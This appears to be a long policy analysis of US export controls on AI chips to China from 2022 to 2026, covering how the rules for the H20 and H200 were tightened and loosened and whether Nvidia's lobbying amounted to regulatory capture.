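| 10 | 10.5 | 5 | Control falls |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | Control falls |

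When a is 1, officials care as much about contributions as about the public, and the firm can secure sales that earn it a profit of 10 by contributing 2. When a is 10, it would have to contribute 20, twice the profit. With these numbers, the contribution needed exceeds the profit once a passes 5.

The firm can still win by lowering officials' estimate of L. If they come to believe that L is 9, they will think lifting the control makes society better off by 1, and they will do it without payment. A smaller change also helps the firm, because each unit it takes off their estimate reduces the necessary payment by a. Persuasion is therefore worth more to the firm when officials care more about the public, and the firm has good reason to try it on an honest official who would refuse any payment it could afford.

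If L is 9, the new estimate is correct and the firm has helped the public by pointing it out. But if L is 12, society loses 2 even though every official acted in good faith. The officials behave the same way in both cases, so an investigator who finds no improper payments still has to find out what L was.

In this example, the firm's success also depends heavily on the losers staying unorganised. Suppose a is 1 and L is 12, and the people who would bear the loss offer their own payment to keep the control. The firm must now beat that payment by 2. Since it can spend at most 10, the losers can stop it by offering just over 8, which is less than the 12 the control is worth to them. Olson argues that they will usually fail to collect the money.

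Studies of tariffs suggest that a is large in practice. When economists fitted the full model to US trade protection in 1983, they found the government put many times more weight on welfare than on contributions. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) found more direct evidence that messages matter. They studied bills from 1999 to 2006 that would suspend tariffs on particular imported goods. With lobbying spending held constant, a suspension was less likely to pass when more competing American firms objected to it. They take this as a sign that the objections contained useful information, although Congress may also dislike upsetting local employers. Neither study covers security controls, where the harm is much harder to estimate than the effect of a tariff.

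Song (2008), in a paper also called *Protection for Sale*, criticises the original model for letting interest groups set the agenda, for assuming that they offer a payment for every possible policy, and for ignoring how laws actually pass. The simplified version has the same faults. Real chip rules involve BIS, three other departments, the White House and Congress, and persuading one of them may not be enough. The model also leaves out foreign governments, although China has used its rare earths to bargain over American export rules. And it separates payments from welfare too sharply, since a company's promise to build a factory can both help a politician win votes and benefit the public.

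Treating L as a single number also hides the risk. A control might guard against a small chance of enormous harm, and officials who expect an average loss of 9 could reasonably keep it because they fear the worst case. Lifting a control is also hard to reverse, because the government can reimpose it but can't easily get back the chips that China bought in between.

### What AI policy experts report

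The evidence from AI policy is thin, but it also suggests that companies influence officials more through their beliefs than through money. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), speaking with people such as congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. Interviewees in 15 of them named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important way for AI companies to affect policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, control over information in nine and donations in only four.

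Several of the tactics the interviewees described would work equally well on chip rules. One interviewee, an expert at a technical research organisation, said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus". Others said big companies can have more control over a trade association's decisions, and so over what appears to be the consensus. That resembles the accusation that Nvidia's general counsel co-opted the Semiconductor Industry Association. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared arguing with them to disputing military statistics with the military, which knows far more about the numbers and can always produce new ones.

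Interviewees worried more about weak or absent rules than about Stigler's classic case of established companies using regulation to keep out competitors. Most didn't think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They would have had trouble agreeing on a test for capture, since together they named 14 goals that regulation should serve.

The counts show which tactics the interviewees thought important, but don't measure whether those tactics changed a decision. Wei and colleagues showed the interviewees a list of possible tactics before asking which mattered. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviews predate Nvidia's victories of 2025 and the recent growth in AI lobbying.

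In a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count such tactics in the news. Their definition of "Big AI" includes Nvidia. They found 249 instances in 100 articles and sorted the tactics into 27 types. Among the most common were efforts to shape public debate and knowledge, and breaking or stretching existing laws. The most frequent justification, in 16% of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

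These numbers depend heavily on who coded the articles and where the articles came from. Two people coded each article separately and at first chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100, then settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. News coverage is also poor evidence of the kind of influence Culpepper described, because that influence works best when journalists aren't interested.

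## How were US chip controls tightened and loosened from 2022 to 2026?

Congress didn't vote on any of the main changes to US chip controls between October 2022 and November 2026. BIS made some of them by publishing rules, and others through a letter to one company or a press release. President Trump announced two payment arrangements before any legal text for them existed. The major changes under President Biden all tightened the controls, while those under Trump have included both tightening and loosening.

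### Early thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them

In late August 2022, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. A general rule followed on 7 October. It covered any chip with both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and links that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which have to keep sharing results. Most applicants for a licence to sell to China could expect a refusal.

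The A100 has a processing score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia gave the A800 the same score but slowed its links to 400, which took the chip outside the rule. It did the same with the H800, which kept the H100's score of 15,832. Chinese customers could therefore buy chips that calculated as fast as the ones BIS had barred. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

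BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the link condition, so that a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to trigger controls. It also began to measure performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that measure, a company could have replaced one powerful chip with several small ones that each scored below 4,800. A lower tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

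Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400. With an area of 814 square millimetres, it also stayed below the 3.2 density limit:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's memory, which the export-control formula leaves out, could deliver 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's 3,350. Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025.

### A worldwide rule that never took hold

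A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing worldwide. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), it also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Close allies faced few limits. Most other countries could each import chips with a combined processing score of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 per chip. Approved data centre operators had separate allowances.

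The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, so companies never had to follow its main requirements.

The press release didn't repeal the diffusion rule, however. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO (2026), in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule. GAO accepted that, but decided that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress for review. BIS didn't formally rescind most of the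 diffusion rule until 19 November 2026, 18 months after it stopped enforcing it.

### The H20: blocked in April, promised licences in July

On 9 April 2025, the press reported that the administration had shelved its plan to restrict the H20 after Jensen Huang's dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Nvidia later told investors that, on the same day, the government had informed it that the H20 needed a licence. On 14 April, officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed.

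Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on chips it had made or ordered for Chinese customers (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*). The eventual charge was $4.5 billion, according to a summary of Nvidia's accounts (Game Industry Library, 2025).

Three months later the administration changed course. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had assured it "that licenses will be granted", though Nvidia still had to apply for each one.

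In August, Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The government never published a regulation requiring the payment, although Digital Watch's *Trump allows Nvidia to sell chips to approved Chinese customers* describes it as a requirement. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees in December 2026 that the administration had expected 15% and that Nvidia hadn't paid it, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026).

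Nvidia reported in November 2025 that it had earned only about $50 million from H20s sold under the new licences, and a 15% share of that would be $7.5 million. In the quarter when the restriction began, it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the licence requirement stopped shipments.

By the time the US government was ready to approve chip sales to China, the Chinese government no longer wanted them. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors" for outside control. Digital Watch reports that China later ordered companies to stop buying Nvidia's products, which pushed them toward Chinese chips.

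### Permission to sell the H200, for 25%

The next decision concerned the H200, a much more powerful chip. Since October 2022, BIS had reviewed license applications for chips this powerful with a presumption of denial. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Teter testified that Trump had considered rates from 5% to 25%, and that Huang had told him 25% would make the sales unviable.

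The government had no simple way to charge the fee, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Instead, it taxes the chips as imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could have shipped it straight to China. Under the new arrangement, the chips go first to the United States, where Nvidia pays a 25% tariff, and then to China. The legal basis is Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt.

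BIS published the matching export rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on 15 January 2026. It took effect the same day, without a public comment period, because export control law exempts such rules from the usual procedure. The rule replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Direct shipments from Taiwan and sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries still face a presumption of denial.

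Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's press release that controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These figures, based on the makers' specifications, show where the limits fall:

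| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The processing limit is barely above the MI325X's score, so BIS seems to have chosen it to allow that chip. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes any weaker model Nvidia or AMD might later design for China.

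The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to those customers, for example, it can export up to 500,000. The count includes shipments since the chip first went on sale, which helps an older product like the H200. The limit for a chip sold only in China would be zero.

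BIS describes this limit as a number of units in the rule's introduction, but as total processing performance in the legal text. The two measures give the same result when an application covers a single chip model. They can differ when it covers several, because a unit count weights weak and strong chips equally.

To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify several other things:

- Exports won't delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
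- The chips aren't for military users or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.
- The buyer has described its physical security and how it screens customers who would use the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States to confirm the chips' specifications.

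The condition on factory capacity could be hard to meet. TrendForce found that the production lines for AI server chips were already full in the second quarter of 2026, so making more H200s might well displace chips for American customers. Nvidia could more easily certify that selling H200s it had already made would not displace them.

Much of the information in these certifications comes from the exporter or its Chinese customer. BIS promised to check "relevant elements" by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The laboratory can confirm what a chip does before export, but not who uses it afterwards. Teter, who helped negotiate the licence terms, testified that he knew of no reviews inside China to confirm that authorised customers were using the H200s. Asked whether Nvidia had verified all the shipments, he said "I don't think we have".

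### Beijing restricts the H200

Huang told reporters on 3 December 2025, after meeting Trump but before Trump approved the H200, that he doubted China would accept the chip, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). When BIS posted the new rule in January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had described China as "rejecting" the chip.

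Six months later, on 14 July 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) notes in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

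In August, China approved its first H200 imports, case by case, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. If each had the same allowance, the total would be up to about a million chips. The volume limit would permit that total only if American customers had bought at least two million.

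AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. The figure comes from two anonymous sources. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, which may explain why the chips could be stored there. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

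On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. She didn't say why or whether shipments would resume, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its forecast for the next quarter included none.

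The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in storage, because it works out to $4,000 per chip, far too little for an H200. At an assumed price of $25,000, it would cover only 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high.

The tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would be $600 million if customs officials valued them at the price Nvidia charged. It could be lower, because an importer may declare a lower value when the chips enter the United States.

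### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for the financial year that ended in January 2025. That was 13% of its total revenue and averaged $4.3 billion a quarter. The figure covers all products, including gaming graphics cards, so it isn't strictly comparable with later figures for licensed AI chips.

After the H20 restriction, Nvidia told investors that it had left Chinese sales of data centre processors out of its forecasts for the first two quarters of its 2027 financial year, which began in late January 2026. In the third quarter, it earned $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper sales to China, a little more than half the earlier quarterly average. These sales made up only about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

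Nvidia has grown very quickly with little revenue from China, which weakens any claim that it needs the Chinese market to stay in business. It could still have earned far more there without US and Chinese restrictions.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Two days after Kress announced the halt, BIS tightened the controls again, this time on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. About 760 H200s would reach that limit. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips among them.

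The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears diversion through these countries. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

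The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually drafts its own export rules. But its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president.

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward broader controls, despite the reversals. The controls do cover more countries and activities, but the limit on what China may buy has moved up and down. The strongest Nvidia chip available there under US rules scored 15,832 in mid-2023, 2,368 after that October's revision, and 15,832 again from January 2026, this time with full-speed links. By then, Nvidia was selling much stronger chips elsewhere.

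| Control | What changed | How long it had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 thresholds, including link speed | Tightened in October 2023 | 12 months |
| October 2023 thresholds, which left out the H20 | Tightened in April 2025, when the H20 needed a licence | About 18 months |
| January 2025 worldwide rule | BIS dropped enforcement in May 2025 and rescinded most of the rule in November 2026 | 4 months, with the main requirements never enforced |
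| April 2025 block on the H20 | Loosened in July 2025, when officials promised licences | 3 months |
| 15% share of H20 revenue, announced in August 2025 | No regulation followed, and Nvidia paid nothing | Never took effect |
| Presumption of denial for chips as strong as the H200, from October 2022 | Loosened in January 2026 | 3 years and 3 months |
| January 2026 case-by-case review, with a 25% tariff | Still in force in early December 2026, but Nvidia had stopped shipping | Nearly 11 months so far |
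| November 2026 limits on rented chips | In force, with public comments open until 19 January 2027 | Less than a month so far |

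## Did Nvidia shape the rules, and did its lobbying cause the reversals?

Nvidia's general counsel has described under oath how he helped negotiate the conditions on which Chinese companies could buy the H200 chip. It is harder to establish whether Nvidia caused the government to allow those sales at all, because other people also wanted them and officials leave very little public record of how they make export rules.

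### How companies take part in export rules

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the main objections before the rule takes effect, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency hasn't justified. Anyone can read the comments, so a researcher who suspects that a company shaped a pollution limit can compare the draft, the company's requests and the final text.

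The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from nearly all of this, including the usual court review. The exemption makes sense because buyers would stockpile chips during a comment period. BIS often asks for comments anyway, but usually after the rule takes effect, as it did with the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

Companies also advise BIS through its technical advisory committees, whose members come from industry and government. The committees advise on performance thresholds and how the controls work in practice, and can meet in private to discuss secret or commercially sensitive information. A committee can also certify that foreign companies already sell a comparable product, which is a recognised ground for loosening a control. The committees give BIS facts it would struggle to find elsewhere, but some of their members work for the companies it regulates.

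Licence applications are confidential, mainly to protect trade secrets. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Act to release the records for AI chips, the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

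That is about a quarter of the total. BIS may have been strict, or the companies may have asked for more than they expected to get. The records also don't show how many chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

### The negotiation over the H200

Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that Jensen Huang was the company's "ultimate policymaker" and that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). Huang thought the chip could help Nvidia compete with Huawei in China. He met Trump on 3 December, and Teter also spoke with the president, the only time he did so as general counsel. Trump announced five days later that he would allow the sales.

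Huang and Trump had bargained over the government's share. Huang, who was chief executive again when he testified in December 2026, said that Trump opened at 50%, that he himself suggested 15%, and that he accepted Trump's decision on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Teter mentioned no figure above 25%. In both accounts, Trump discussed the share with Nvidia before BIS had published a rule.

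The security conditions took longer. In late January 2026 officials said they would approve a sale to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, but Nvidia wouldn't accept the customer-screening requirement as drafted. The requirement was meant to keep the chips away from China's military, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026). Nvidia said it was only an intermediary and that unworkable terms would send buyers to non-American chips, according to *Nvidia's China H200 Exports Still Stalled as U.S. Presses Strict KYC Terms* (Particle.news).

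Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted one set of licence terms, and in early 2026 he sent Teter a draft. Teter forwarded it to Chinese customers and asked whether they could comply. AsiaOne names ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the committee's summary lists the last two only as "perhaps". The customers raised concerns and proposed edits, which Teter combined into a single position and sent to US officials. Then, at Kessler's request, he joined a call with several government agencies to explain which conditions the customers would accept.

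One disputed point was how closely cloud companies had to check their own customers. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some of the screening only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter couldn't recall the final threshold, but said detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. If the proposed threshold applied to chip purchases, it would equal 40,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 each, about 20 times as many chips as DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model.

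Officials and Nvidia have also given different impressions of the inspections. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that Chinese buyers had to submit to inspections, according to FDD (2026), a think tank that favours a hard line on China. He didn't say whether any had taken place. Teter couldn't recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections, and said he hadn't started any.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) puts this episode under a heading that begins "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write" the American conditions. That wording is the committee's own and goes further than the testimony. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the department added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. "Helped write"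 also suggests that officials adopted the edits. Teter said he passed the edits on, but neither the committee's summary nor the press coverage of the transcript identifies one that ended up in a licence.

Officials have good reason to ask whether buyers can meet a condition, since a condition that no buyer will accept amounts to a ban. But Kessler relied on a seller that would earn nothing unless the buyers agreed, and Teter chose how to summarise what the buyers wanted. According to the committee, Teter, who presented the buyers' case to US agencies, also questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Preventing it was one of the main reasons for the conditions.

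Kessler also pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three anonymous sources in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Overruling another department isn't improper in itself, because the licensing process lets the losing side appeal. But it does suggest that the approvals came from political leaders rather than from a consensus among the agencies.

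### What would count as capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that people allege capture too readily, often just because a company got what it wanted. They say a critic has to set out a defensible account of the public interest, which others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. The critic also has to show that the industry intended the move and did enough to plausibly cause it.

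Their definition also requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still helps but less than it should. The H200 decision could only be weak capture, since US rules still bar China from buying Nvidia's best chips.

Regulators can be captured without a corrupt motive. In a chapter of the same book, the law professor James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's view of the world because they identify with its people, respect their status or spend a lot of time with them. An official captured in this way sincerely believes that what is good for the company is good for the country, and is therefore hard to distinguish from one who reached the same view independently.

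### Do chip sales to China serve American interests?

Nvidia assumes that Chinese developers will get AI chips from somebody. It argues that if they buy from Nvidia, they will write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and will find it expensive to switch later. Huawei would then have fewer customers, less money for research and fewer programmers finding faults in its products. The United States would keep its leverage over China as a supplier, and Nvidia could spend the profits on better chips. Huang told Congress that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year.

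Huang would allow more chip sales to China than current policy does. Asked about Nvidia's much stronger Blackwell chips, he said selling them to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Some officials have made the same case. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The H200 does have a software advantage. Unlike most Chinese AI chips, it runs CUDA, which makes it easier to move existing models onto it and link many chips together, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*.

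Critics reply that production, rather than demand, has limited Huawei's sales. In June 2025 Kessler himself told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a chip from Nvidia adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. BIS approved about 580,000 H200s for China between December 2025 and May 2026, nearly three times Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's 2025 output.

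An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, while an H20 has about 15% as much. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Chinese companies' share of just over 5% would be equivalent to roughly 750,000 H100s.

| | Chips | Equivalent in H100s | Relative to Chinese companies' compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
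| A year of H20 sales at the early 2025 rate | 1.5 million | 230,000 | 31% |
| Licensed H200 sales in the quarter to October 2026 | 96,000 | 96,000 | 13% |
| H200s approved from December 2025 to May 2026 | 580,000 | 580,000 | 77% |

The figures in the first two rows are Nvidia's revenue divided by assumed prices of $12,000 for an H20 and $25,000 for an H200. The H20 figure is based on assumed sales of $4.6 billion a quarter, and the H200 figure counts all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper revenue as H200 sales. The 750,000 figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the percentages are probably too high. Buyers also had to keep many of the approved chips outside mainland China.

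Even so, the approved H200s could have added more than 50% to the compute Chinese companies owned. China would still have been far behind the United States, whose largest cloud companies own most of the world's compute.

The H20 decision also mattered more for running trained models than the chip's low score for processing performance suggests, because a year's worth of H20s could move more than twice as much data to and from memory each second as all the approved H200s.

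Nvidia can fairly point out that Huawei kept advancing. By August 2026, James was reporting that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market and that it might be too late for Nvidia. Nvidia attributes this to the US government keeping American companies out. But Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20 within weeks of the US promising to license it, and they later held back the H200.

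Beijing's behaviour is a problem for the dependence argument. If the Chinese government decides how many American chips come in, it can import enough to give Chinese companies the computing power they lack and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei, which would keep most of its customers.

Depending on Nvidia also hasn't stopped Chinese developers from building strong models. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), made this point in a letter to Lutnick about DeepSeek. Nvidia had defended its work with DeepSeek as a way "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel", meaning more users make its platform more valuable. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), Moolenaar argued that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get much more out of its H800 chips. DeepSeek was the kind of loyal customer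 Nvidia wants, and it used the chips to compete with American AI companies.

The disagreement is partly about whether it matters more who sells the world's chips or who has the strongest AI over the next few years. The first concern is a reason to support the sales, and the second is a reason to oppose them, because the extra computing power arrives at once, while any dependence on the chips takes years to bring any benefit. The controls were originally meant to address the second concern, and by that standard the critics of the H200 decision have the better argument.

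The fee is hard to justify on either view. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, pointed out that taking a share of H20 revenue makes American chips more expensive relative to Huawei's, which undermines the aim of keeping China dependent on American chips (TBPN Digest, *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell*, 2025). The same objection applies to the 25% tariff on the H200, which also doesn't make the chips any safer if they are dangerous in Chinese hands.

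### The worldwide rule

The diffusion rule of January 2025 had a defensible purpose, since chips could reach China through other countries and worldwide licensing would have made that harder. Microsoft's objection that the limits would help Chinese suppliers was also reasonable. So it isn't clear that dropping the rule moved policy away from the public interest.

Nvidia wanted the rule gone, and so did Microsoft and Oracle. But Trump had strong reasons of his own to discard it. Biden issued it in his last week in office, and Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

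Diplomacy mattered too. On 13 May 2025, when BIS said it wouldn't enforce the Biden rule, Trump was in Saudi Arabia. The same day, Nvidia announced it would supply 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. The rule would have made large sales to the Gulf much harder. Nvidia's campaign may have affected the timing or details of the reversal, but there is little evidence that the rule would have survived without it.

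### The H20

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it was restricting the H20 because of the security risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it promised licences without showing that this risk had gone away. By the government's own account of the public interest, policy moved toward what Nvidia wanted. Huang had lobbied for the change and met Trump shortly before it.

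Trade talks are a strong rival explanation, because the officials involved offered it. In April, China had restricted exports of rare earths, including magnets that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Lutnick said in July that the H20 was part of the trade deal over magnets. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the control a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks in Geneva and London.

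These statements don't rule out Nvidia's influence. An administration looking for something to give China would prefer a concession that seemed to give up little, and Huang had spent months telling officials that this one did. But his access hadn't been enough in April, when the government imposed the licence requirement despite his dinner at Mar-a-Lago. The most plausible difference in July is that Trump also wanted something to offer China.

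Revenue explains less of the H20 reversal, because the government had already promised the licences in July. Trump told reporters in August that he had asked for 20% of the H20 revenue and Huang had bargained him down to 15%. The money may still have affected when the government issued the licences. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in late August that some Chinese customers had received licences "over the past few weeks". Harrell warned at the time that a revenue share would give the Commerce Department a financial motive to approve sales.

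The government gained less from the deal than Nvidia did. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* reports that Teter testified he told officials Nvidia wouldn't pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". Nvidia kept its licences but shipped few chips under them.

### The H200

The case for Nvidia's influence is strongest here. Under presidents of both parties, the government had tried to keep chips this powerful out of China. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing the day after Trump's announcement called it "a sea change in U.S. technology policy". The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a willingness to replace strict exclusion with managed access. Huang asked for the change in person and agreed to a price, and his general counsel then worked on the conditions.

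Officials may still have decided on the merits. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports that Trump concluded the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market with everything Nvidia makes. If they really debated that whole range, it would suggest they didn't simply do what Huang asked. But Bloomberg's account comes from one anonymous person familiar with the deliberations.

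The reasoning also overlooks production volume. Huawei can match an Nvidia system by linking many more of its own chips, but that doesn't mean it can make enough chips to supply the whole country. Much of the controls' effect comes from this shortage of chips, which doesn't show up when one system is compared with another.

An official's belief may itself be a result of lobbying. Huang had been warning publicly and privately about Huawei's progress, and Nvidia had better information about Chinese customers than most of the people weighing the decision. If Huang convinced Trump that Huawei had caught up, then Nvidia's lobbying helped cause the decision, whether or not Huang was right. Other advisers had also come to believe that Huawei had caught up, so it is hard to say how much difference Huang made.

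Trade bargaining explains the H200 decision less well than the H20 one. Trump did say he had told Xi Jinping, China's president, about the decision, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm, argues that case-by-case review gives Washington more leverage in talks with Beijing because it can approve more or fewer licences. But the two governments had already agreed their truce on rare earths on 30 October 2025, and Huang himself doubted that China would accept the chips, so allowing the sales may not have been much of a concession.

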